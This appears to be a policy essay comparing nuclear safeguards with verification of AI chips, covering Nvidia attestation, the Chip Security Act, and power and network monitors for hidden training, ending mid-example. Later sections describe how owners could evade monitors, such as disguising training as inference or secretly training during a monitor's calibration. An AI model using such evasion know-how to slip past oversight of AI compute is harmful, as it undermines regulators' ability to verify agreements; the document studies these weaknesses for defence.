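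*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) replaced Euratom's 2005 rules and has applied since 6 July 2025. A 2022 evaluation had found that the old rules worked but were becoming less effective, mostly because of changes in technology and the nuclear sector. Some of the reporting forms apply later, the last of them from 16 October 2028, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator.

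The regulation addresses the late planning that made Rokkasho expensive. An operator must send the Commission a preliminary description of a new plant as soon as it has defined the main design options. Fuller information is due by the first application for a construction licence, and the complete declaration at least 200 days before nuclear material arrives. Euratom's inspectors must respond to a declaration with initial observations, including on essential equipment, within six months. Such a deadline might have helped JNFL, because the IAEA had JNFL's design early but couldn't yet say what it needed.

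The Commission then adopts a decision with specific safeguards provisions for each larger plant, after consulting the operator and the member State. Cameras and seals must follow arrangements agreed with the operator. None of these articles mentions shared instruments, so sharing still depends on separate agreements, and the IAEA's participation requires its own approval through a Joint Use Arrangement.

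The Commission's reimbursement rules could affect such agreements. It reimburses an operator for special services only under an agreement that defines the costs, and it does not pay for work done before the agreement is signed. An operator who installs a signal splitter before then might therefore have to pay for it. It is sensible to agree on the costs while the plant is still being designed.

### Fuel that nobody will measure again

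The new regulation has separate questionnaires for encapsulation plants and geological repositories, two types of facility that had no counterpart when the partnership began. If a camera fails at a reactor, inspectors can usually repeat a measurement, but they can't once the fuel is in a sealed canister underground. The IAEA and Euratom therefore both need an unbroken record from the last measurement of each fuel assembly until its canister is underground.

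Finland is closest to starting disposal. Its nuclear regulator concluded in August 2026 that safety was no obstacle to an operating licence for the plant and repository built by Posiva, the Finnish waste company. The goal is to be ready to start by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). As of September, the licence had not been issued, and the ministry was free to prepare its proposal to the government (BalticWind.EU, 2026).

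By October 2025, most of the safeguards equipment was in place and the trial run of the encapsulation plant was finished (Rimppi 2025, *Non Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel*). One of the measuring methods is passive gamma emission tomography. Detectors record the gamma rays that the fuel gives off, mainly from caesium-137, and a computer reconstructs a cross-section of the assembly. Inspectors can use the image to tell a normal fuel rod from an empty channel or a dummy rod, so they can see whether someone has taken rods out of the middle. It isn't clear which of the Finnish instruments the IAEA and Euratom share.

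The 2019 Sandia study by Finch and colleagues used the design of Sweden's planned encapsulation plant to work out in detail what inspectors could learn from the operator's own machines. Cranes and hoists lift the assemblies out of storage and into canisters. Automatic vehicles then carry each canister through stations that fit and weld the lid, test the weld, and machine and clean the surface. If each machine reported the mass it was carrying and the direction in which it moved, inspectors could follow every item from the final measurement onwards and notice undeclared operations. Finch and colleagues expect that this could shorten inspections or make them less frequent.

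Weighing detects a missing assembly more easily on the crane than on the vehicle. If an assembly weighs 300 kg and a loaded canister weighs 25 tonnes, a crane missing its assembly would give an obviously wrong reading. A vehicle carrying a canister with one assembly missing would show a difference of only 1.2 per cent, which an ordinary industrial sensor might not reliably detect. A steel dummy of the right weight would pass both checks. Tomography could expose the dummy, but only before the canister closes, so weighing is useful mainly for showing that nobody exchanged an item after the tomography.

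Finch and colleagues point to existing systems that could supply the data link, including Euratom's RADAR software and the signal-copying boxes whose data Euratom received during the trial at Springfields. If the plant sent each inspectorate its own signed copy of the crane's data, the IAEA would not have to rely on Euratom for it, though both would still rely on the operator's crane.

Sharing also creates a risk here that matters less at a reactor. When the IAEA and Euratom ran separate cameras, one could fail while the other kept recording. If they share one camera and it fails, both lose the record, and neither can recover it once the canister is buried. The two could keep the savings from joint inspections and common procedures and still install a second, technically different camera or detector between the final measurement and the shaft.

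## How a chipmaker's attestation compares with an operator's instrument

The IAEA and Euratom can guard against a camera failure by installing a second camera of a different make. A regulator that wants to know which AI chips are in a distant data centre has less choice. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, can send signed reports about themselves, but the chipmaker supplies nearly everything needed to check those reports.

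### From a key in the chip to a verdict

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a common description of remote attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It divides the work into roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence. The reference value provider, also typically the manufacturer, supplies the values that a device in good order should report. The verifier compares the evidence with those values, and the relying party, which could be a regulator, acts on the result. One organization can hold several roles.

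Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, holds most of them for its own products. The table lists the steps behind one attestation report, from the chip's manufacture to the decision based on the report, using the services described in Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*.

| What happens | Role | Does Nvidia supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip gets a private signing key, and a certificate vouches for the matching public key | Endorser | Yes |
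| Someone requests a report and sends a nonce, a random number used only once | Verifier or relying party | No, though the request normally goes through Nvidia's software |
| The chip measures its firmware and settings | Attester | Yes, in the chip |
| The chip signs the measurements and the nonce | Attester | Yes, in the chip |
| A service confirms that the certificate is still valid | Endorser | Yes |
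| Another service provides the reference values | Reference value provider | Yes |
| Software compares the two sets of values and gives a verdict | Verifier | Yes, in Nvidia's cloud or on the customer's computer |
| Somebody decides what to do about the verdict | Relying party | No |

A measurement here is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software that changes if anyone alters a single bit of it. If the measurements are $h_1, \dots, h_k$ and the nonce is $n$, the chip sends

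$$r = n \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_k, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(r)$$

The verifier accepts the report if the chip's certificate leads back to Nvidia, the signature is valid, the nonce is the one the verifier sent, and every $h_i$ equals its reference value $h_i^*$. The nonce is the only part that has to come from someone other than Nvidia, which supplies the certificate, the hardware that calculates $h_i$ and $s$, and the list of $h_i^*$.

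The software that takes the measurements also has to be measured. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which each layer measures the next before starting it. Code in permanent memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system. Nothing measures the code in permanent memory, so the endorser has to vouch for it. Everything signed later depends on that code, as a scale's readings depend on its load cell.

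Using another company's verifier removes only part of this dependence. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can check Nvidia's chips with a verifier that Intel runs instead of forwarding the evidence to Nvidia's cloud. According to Intel, this local verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. Intel can therefore do the comparison, but Nvidia still determines which measurements and certificates count as valid.

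Nvidia describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic and unmodified, and it titles a guide to verification by its own cloud service *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Both descriptions make sense for a customer who fears that a hacker has taken over its servers, because the hacker can't change reference values held in Nvidia's cloud. In safeguards terms, the confirmation is independent of the data-centre owner but not of Nvidia.

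### Software that locates chips

The commercial product closest to regulatory use is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia offers free to the owners and users of its data-centre chips. A small program that customers install on their servers sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia publishes the program's source code so anyone can see what it collects. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the program also collects signed measurements, and Nvidia's verifier returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper chips, but without attestation.

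The location feature was optional at first, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. They must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said more than 100,000 chips were already covered, which is a small share of what it has sold and probably fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" it runs in its own cloud.

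Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method it would use to check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The signed measurements Nvidia has described show that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not where it is. Nvidia's services also collect internet addresses, which usually suggest a country, but an owner can route traffic through a computer elsewhere. Unless the location is derived from data the chip signs, it is closer to a reading from the unauthenticated chart recorders at Karlsruhe than to one from a sealed instrument.

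The evidence also reaches the government indirectly. The chip reports to Nvidia, which gives the result to the customer, who uses it in a BIS audit. In a nuclear plant, this would count as an operator's declaration with good supporting paperwork. The evidence could count as an inspector's measurement if BIS sent its own nonce and received the signed report directly.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some such mechanism compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By July it was set to enter the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval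 needed to attach it to the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The Act was likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the package.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept evidence of very different strength. Periodic inspections or inventories at the site would count. So would periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it controls the chips and can account for them all, if the Commerce Secretary is satisfied that its control is continuous and secure. The draft would also accept "ping-based" checks through a trusted landmark server. In safeguards terms, an inspection, a declaration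 and an instrument reading would all satisfy the same requirement.

A ping can be strong evidence because of the speed of light. The landmark server, at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. If the reply takes time $t$, the chip can be no further away than

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km, which includes peninsular Malaysia. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a reply slower but not faster, and a relay computer in Malaysia that forwarded the nonce to China would only add to the delay. The method fails if the smuggler can copy the chip's private key, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

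The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his recollection is modest evidence that tracking is feasible. Nvidia's announcement three weeks later that it would require its customers to use location software is better evidence. Nvidia has published no test of whether tracking would stop a determined smuggler.

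### Who is using the chips

Even a perfect location report doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent computing time on chips that never leave Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against such remote access, which took effect three days later (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Nvidia said it was implementing the rule worldwide and supported a law to give it a firmer legal basis. An attestation could help a cloud company show which chips it rents out, but the company would have to identify its tenants from contracts, payments and other records.

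The Commerce Department has also considered making the chipmaker do more of the monitoring. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report of March 2026, describes an unfinished draft. Even shipments of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed a licence unless the maker monitored their use and prevented buyers from linking them into clusters. It isn't clear what became of the draft. The approach would have been unusual by nuclear standards, because the instrument's supplier would also have done part of the inspection.

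### China's questions about back doors

China raised the opposite concern, that chips might report or do too much. At the end of July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A few days later Nvidia said publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported. Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

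It is unclear whether the Chinese regulator ever published a finding. The dispute now affects fewer sales, because Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could ship to China under licence, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

The Chip Security Act would not forbid the features China suspects, though its supporters say it would. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, by an American advocacy group, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only says that nobody may construe the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add such a feature voluntarily, and another law could require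 it. Foster intends to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The prospect of that bill probably matters more to a Chinese official than any assurance about the current one.

Attestation requests are open and the chip only reports, so attestation is not a back door in Nvidia's sense. But Nvidia states in its privacy notice that it collects internet addresses and each chip's unique identity when customers use its attestation services. A foreign data centre that checks its chips every day through Nvidia's cloud therefore gives an American company a fairly current list of its chips and where it connects from. A State that hosts a foreign monitoring station has the same worry about what the station sends abroad. Nvidia cannot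 offer the IAEA's answer, which is a promise from an international body that States have already agreed to inform.

### Third party, seller and interested party

A nuclear operator is the inspected party and often supplies the instrument, so it has both the motive to falsify a reading and the access to do it. With an American regulator and a foreign data centre, the motive and the access ordinarily belong to different parties. The data-centre owner might want to hide a diversion, but Nvidia holds the keys and has made no promises about what the owner does with the chips. To produce a false attestation, the owner would have to break the chip's protection or get Nvidia's help. This is a considerable advantage over the scale in a nuclear plant, which the operator can falsify without anyone's help.

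But Nvidia has a stake in whether the owner is found to have diverted chips. It earns money from the owner, and such a finding could lose it a customer and raise questions about its own compliance, since US export rules bind Nvidia too. In the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, Nvidia was both a source of evidence about a customer and a seller whose own sales were part of the inquiry. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed over possible export violations since 2024, and the company says its business is lawful. According to a government statement that NPR reported, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list by June 2025.

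The State could order Nvidia to change its evidence, just as it could order a fuel manufacturer to change the records that inspectors use at a reprocessing plant. This weakness matters most for a regulator outside the United States.

Suppose a foreign government wanted to verify a promise about a data centre in the United States, with American chips and an American owner. The IAEA plans for the possibility that a State is helping the operator cheat, and by that standard the owner, the chipmaker and the US government would count as a single adversary. They could cheat without touching a chip in the data centre. Nvidia could certify a key that belonged to an ordinary computer, which would then pass as a genuine accelerator. It could also add a reference value for altered firmware, and its verifier would then accept that firmware. Each report would carry a valid signature, so the foreign regulator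 could not find the fault by checking signatures.

The possibility of such a plan makes the same report stronger evidence for some recipients than for others. This doesn't mean that such a plan exists, just as the IAEA's threat model isn't an accusation against Japan. BIS can subpoena Nvidia, examine its factories' records and prosecute it. A European regulator has some of this power over Nvidia's European business, and a Chinese regulator can ban sales, as China's leverage over the H20 showed. Neither can compel evidence from Nvidia's headquarters or from the US government.

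### What the IAEA does with outside vendors

The IAEA also buys instruments from companies, so buying from a vendor isn't in itself the problem. But the IAEA has an instrument studied for weaknesses before authorizing it, and then controls the repairs, updates and test standards itself.

The IAEA therefore relies on the vendor's word mainly at purchase. If the maker of an IAEA camera went out of business, the IAEA would have trouble finding spare parts but could still check the signatures on its pictures. A regulator that used Nvidia's attestation services would need Nvidia's current certificates and reference values for as long as it wanted attestation results. In the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, a verifier can instead store the keys of particular devices and trust them directly, after checking with the endorser once or analyzing the device's security. That would reduce dependence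 on later endorsements, but someone would still have to establish what a correct measurement is.

### Where chips are harder to check than plutonium

A scale and the drum on it are separate objects, so an inspector can take the drum to another scale or test the first scale with a known weight. An accelerator's measuring circuits are part of the accelerator. Birkholz and colleagues treat it as normal for one entity to contain both the part that collects evidence and the part it measures, and they require the designer to isolate the two from each other. If the isolation fails, the measured part can falsify its own report. The IAEA fitted its own gauges to 12 tanks at Rokkasho, but an inspector can't replace an accelerator's measuring circuits with a trusted set.

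Inspectors also can't go back and measure a computation after it ends. If an operator removes 2 kg of plutonium in March, a sample or a stocktaking in April can still reveal the loss. When a training run ends, its owner can copy the model elsewhere and clear the memory, leaving the chips as they were before. The attestation report wouldn't have recorded the run anyway. The results listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements and nonce match. A chip that trains a forbidden model on approved firmware passes all these checks.

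The comparison is more favourable when attestation is used for inventories. Chips can be counted individually, like sealed fuel assemblies, so the records should match the count exactly, and each chip has a unique key. However, a chip that fails to report may be missing or merely switched off. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 were switched off or awaiting repair on a given day, 1,000 chips would fail to report for innocent reasons, and a smuggler could try to hide a shipment among them. The copying box at Springfields had a similar gap, because a disconnected cable looked the same as a day with no activity.

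The number of chips also changes the inspector's work. Spending 15 minutes on each of 100,000 accelerators, as inspectors do on a drum of waste at Rokkasho, would take 25,000 hours, or about 3,100 eight-hour days. That is roughly what the IAEA spent in a year on all the States under the Euratom agreement before the 1992 partnership. Random sampling would reduce the work: if 1 per cent of the chips were fakes or had altered hardware, checking about 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But nobody can see inside a chip's package in 15 minutes, and opening it usually destroys the chip.

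The IAEA can insist on having someone present when an instrument and its key are installed, but an accelerator gets its key at manufacture, long before a regulator takes an interest in it. As with the IAEA's tokens, the key is safer if the chip generates it and never releases the private half. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even then, an attacker could substitute their own public key and have the maker endorse it. A regulator that wasn't in the factory has to trust the maker's account of what happened there.

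The chip then spends years in the owner's building without an inspector's seal. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes many attacks possible, and for highly protected devices they mention defences against opening the chip and disturbing its power supply or clock. Such attacks need a good laboratory, which the IAEA assumes its adversary has.

Firmware updates cause the most routine trouble. The IAEA approves every change to a shared instrument, but Nvidia produces reference values as part of building new firmware, and its verifier accepts the new version without a regulator's approval. Nvidia also withdraws old versions, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users whose driver or firmware has been revoked to switch to another version. This is good security practice, but if an outside laboratory needed six months to study a version and Nvidia released a new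 one every two months, the study would be three versions out of date when it was published.

Outsiders may not know what a match covers. In a post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer sets out the steps for a Hopper chip, from the nonce to the comparison of measurements, but still asks the question in the title. This is one user's question, and Nvidia's engineers presumably know the answer. A regulator would need it too, just as inspectors at Springfields had to learn what the bytes on the cable meant.

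### Where chips are easier

New accelerators have signing built in, which avoids the cost of adding it later, as was done at Rokkasho. A Blackwell chip signs its own measurements before they leave the chip, so nobody has to protect the cable. Only newer products benefit. Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation for Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, and chips already in use will not gain new hardware.

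A chip can also answer a challenge within seconds, at any hour, without an escort or scaffolding. If the regulator chooses the nonce, the operator cannot reuse an old report. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only that the device signed after receiving it. The measurements in the report could be older, and the chip's state could change right after it signs. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times reduce this uncertainty and cost far less than frequent visits to a plant would.

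Mass production is probably the greatest advantage. Each tank at Rokkasho needed its own calibration, and the IAEA could not learn much about one from testing another. Accelerators of one model share a design, so a thorough study of a few could apply to all of them. If such a study cost $5 million, it would add $50 to the cost of each of 100,000 chips, less than the parts for one copying box. Nvidia has argued that product security needs "independent validation". Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the Commerce Department has made third-party testing a condition for licences to sell H200s to China. However, testing a chip for an export licence is not the same as trying to forge its reports.

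The study would cover the whole fleet only if the chips in the data centre matched those in the laboratory. The regulator would therefore have to pick its test chips at random from working data centres, since a maker could prepare special ones. Identical chips also share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a way to extract keys from one accelerator may be able to do it to every accelerator of that model, whereas defeating a nuclear plant's scale compromises only that scale. No update could fix the flaw if it were in the chip's permanent memory.

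## Applying the safeguards rules to evidence from AI chips

One flaw could let an attacker forge reports from every accelerator of the same model, so a regulator needs some evidence that doesn't come from the chip, much as nuclear inspectors needed more than the operator's scale. Researchers who study possible AI agreements have borrowed from nuclear verification for several years. In 2023, Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear arms control, and Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed checking declared training by re-running parts of it.

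*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys security features inside chips, devices attached from outside, and evidence from people such as whistleblowers. Its supplementary measures include two IAEA practices, tamper-evident cameras and checking a building's design for hidden rooms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, a determined State could get around both the chip features and the external devices.

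### Rules for the chip

The IAEA tries to influence an instrument's design before anyone builds it. A chip regulator would likewise have to tell designers what it needs before they fix the layout. For example, it might ask for a part of the chip that handles only security. Baker and colleagues propose developing such designs openly, having experts vet them, and then getting leading chipmakers to adopt them. This is technically feasible, but chipmakers have commercial reasons to resist anything that slows a chip or delays its release. New designs also do nothing for chips already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

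For a vulnerability test, an outside laboratory would try to extract a key or forge a report with the resources available to a State. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely invite leading laboratories to run such tests. Even certified hardware can be vulnerable, as a graduate student with a laptop showed in 2020 by breaking a certified Intel security module. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of which mechanisms are ready for use, still classes attestation on AI accelerators as needing research before regulators could use it. Regulators could commission the tests now, but it is much less certain that today's chips would pass.

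The IAEA installs every update to a shared instrument itself, which a chip regulator couldn't do across thousands of data centres. The regulator could instead keep its own list of approved firmware measurements and reject reports showing any others. Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator and the data-centre owner work out these measurements together, by emulating an approved start-up in a protected environment, so that neither has to rely on the designer's figures. Only the maker signs firmware on today's chips, so the regulator could refuse to recognize a new version but couldn't stop the owner from installing it. Provisional approval for urgent security fixes would prevent long delays, but until full approval the regulator would be accepting firmware nobody had examined.

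A chip maker that can certify keys without anyone else's approval can also certify a fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a chip's private key must exist only inside its protected environment, because anyone with a copy could forge results. To prevent fakes, a regulator could require its own signature on each new certificate, in addition to the maker's, and have staff in the factory to see where the keys come from. The cryptography is routine, but getting access to the factory would be hard, especially for a foreign regulator. For chips already installed, the regulator could record each public key during a site visit and reject any key that appears later without explanation. This would expose fake keys certified after the visit, but not private keys copied in the factory.

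### Rules for handling the evidence

An owner should declare its accelerators' activity before it learns what the regulator measured. This is easy to arrange. Each day the owner could send a hash of its declaration, which fixes the contents without revealing them, and supply the full text later. The rule offers less protection here than in a nuclear plant, because the owner can put its own meter beside the regulator's and get almost the same reading. The regulator can still keep secret its alarm threshold and which hours it plans to examine.

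At Rokkasho only 12 of the 92 monitored tanks have the inspectors' own gauges. Baker and colleagues apply similar grading to data centres. Precise checks might need a sensor or network tap for every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices worldwide, but one sensor per server rack would be enough if the regulator accepted larger errors. With 32 accelerators to a rack, a site with 10,000 would need 313 sensors. Rokkasho's operator knows where the monitoring is weakest, but the regulator could keep a data centre's owner from knowing this by moving a few higher-precision sensors around at random.

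When authentication costs too much, the IAEA has sometimes given up sharing and measured the material itself, as it did with Rokkasho's waste drums. An AI regulator can't always do that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a harsher fallback, which would require owners to switch off hardware that nobody can adequately verify. Inspectors or other approved means would confirm that it stays off. This is easy to check, since a chip without power draws no current, but idling 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would tie up $300 million. That cost would give owners a strong reason to help make verification work, though it would also punish honest owners whose chips happen to be hard to verify.

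### Meters the owner can't adjust

A regulator's own power meter is the closest equivalent to the IAEA's own gauge on a tank. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the current while the chip trained models, ran finished ones (inference) or did other work. Software that learned from these traces distinguished the three with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Training is recognizable mainly because the current dips briefly at regular intervals, when the chip pauses to update the model's parameters.

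They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even without examples of that disguise to learn from. The fourth mixes small updates to a fraction of the parameters with ordinary inference, and the detector caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. A rule that looked for the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so the result is little evidence of how well it would catch a new one.

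A regulator could avoid installing probes by reading the chip's own counters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) take readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia's chips already provide, without slowing the work. But the owner's software reads the counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could replay old readings from permitted work. In safeguards terms, the counter data are unsigned readings from an operator's instrument.

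Both of these detectors learn from examples of training, the work that an agreement might forbid. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead learns only from the declared work and treats anything different as suspicious. Software at Rokkasho similarly compares tank readings with reference patterns. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

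That rate would be unmanageable at a large site if every alarm needed an inspector. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 accelerators would produce about 27,000 a day, though this estimate rests on a single event. The regulator could choose to respond only when many accelerators raise the alarm at once, since large training runs use many together. If false alarms were independent, about three accelerators would raise one in any ten seconds, whereas hidden training on 3,000 could set off thousands. An alarm would also show only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which leads to an investigation and isn't proof of a violation.

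The reference recording is the weak point. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one of the disguised runs. An owner could therefore hide such a run by secretly training for 90 seconds during a half-hour calibration. The monitor would raise no extra alarms and would still detect undisguised training, so an easy test wouldn't reveal the problem. Inspectors at Rokkasho witnessed the calibration of the most important tanks for a similar reason. Kimpson recommends that the regulator witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and test the monitor with samples of forbidden work that closely resemble the declared work.

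Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* that, in the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. The energy used per operation varies widely, so an owner can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. In a demonstration on older A100 accelerators, they hid work worth 19 to 41 per cent of capacity without raising the measured energy above what the declared work alone could use.

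Re-running the declared work on trusted hardware would reduce the worst case to about a third of capacity, but only if the regulator knew the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can observe that today. With further assumptions about the hidden work, the figure falls to about 6 per cent. Suppose each of 10,000 accelerators can do $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the owner wants to hide $10^{26}$ operations, the level above which a former US executive order required developers to report a model:

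| Share of capacity that could stay hidden | Time to hide $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|
| 116 per cent (meter and a check of the number format) | 100 days |
| 34 per cent (declared work re-run, clock speed known) | 340 days |
| 5.9 per cent (all further assumptions hold) | 5.4 years |

At a site with 100,000 accelerators, even 5.9 per cent would be enough in about six and a half months. A fixed percentage error matters more at a larger site, as it does at a reprocessing plant.

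These results are consistent with Kimpson's detection rates. The monitor flags any current that doesn't look like the declared work, but Kimpson tested it only on disguises that didn't adapt to it. The worst-case calculation uses only the total energy and gives the owner every advantage. A monitor's performance against a capable State is probably somewhere between Kimpson's rates and the worst case, but nobody has measured it.

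A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the owner's control could detect training in which many chips work in step, and that hiding it would be expensive. This result comes from a model of a data centre and still needs to be tested at a real one.

All these studies assume the owner can't interfere with the meter. But it would be in the owner's server room for years, where someone could bypass it with a second power cable. The meter would need a tamper-indicating enclosure, signed readings and inspection visits, like any IAEA instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

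### Copying the traffic

A network tap is closer to signal branching, because it copies data that the owner is already sending. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the links between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The device rewrites parts of each data packet, and adjusts its timing, where the owner could have hidden a message.
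2. It hashes the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the regulator. The owner has to store the original data.
3. Later, the regulator picks hashes at random, and the owner supplies the data behind them to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the same output.

The hashes also enforce the rule that the owner declares first, because the owner can't change its stored data once the regulator has the hashes. The regulator can check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

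Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. Glass splitters divide the light in the fibre, so each side can compare copies on its own equipment, and the owner can confirm that the regulator receives only hashes. This addresses the concern of the host in Simmons's seismic problem, who wanted to read everything a foreign station sent out. Cankaya and colleagues trace the idea of rewriting messages to remove hidden ones partly to Simmons.

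The operator at Springfields insisted above all that the box never delay or alter the scale's data, but this device has to delay and alter the traffic to remove hidden messages. The device also exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

Even a perfect tap on the outside links would miss a training run whose results stayed in the building or were carried out on a disk. Taps between the accelerators would capture more, but Baker and colleagues write that the strongest versions would require makers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. They add that taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes separate processors that would issue verifiable receipts for the data each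 workload used. These receipts would give the regulator more detail than a hash, but the regulator would also have to authenticate the processors.

### Taking boards out

An inspector can check the chips themselves by picking boards at random from working servers and taking them to a laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests starting with a simpler check, in which inspectors count the chips, match their unique identifiers to the records and look for signs of tampering. The laboratory could also run known work on a removed board and compare the board's signed report with measurements from outside instruments, much as inspectors test a scale with their own weights.

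The most thorough examination destroys the chip. Technicians strip away its layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope, and check that the layout matches the design the maker disclosed. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping each of many copies to a different layer, scanning them all at once, and examining only the parts that matter for security.

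The sample is useful only if the board that reaches the laboratory is the one the inspector picked. Rokkasho's sample jugs had the same problem, and the inspectorates solved it by tracking each jug through the pipes. The inspector could watch the board being removed, seal it in a container on the spot and keep it under guard.

The test a laboratory needs depends on who might have tampered with the equipment. If the owner has altered some boards, comparing them with normal ones may reveal the changes. If the maker has put the same false reporting into every chip, all the boards will match, and only checking the chips' reports against an outside measurement could expose it. Even that check could fail if the firmware detects that it is in a laboratory and reports accurately there.

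### An example with 10,000 accelerators

Suppose an owner declares a site with 10,000 accelerators that only answer chatbot users or stand idle. There are three ways it could cheat:

- The owner lies without help. It has sold 500 accelerators and secretly trains a model on 3,000 of the others.
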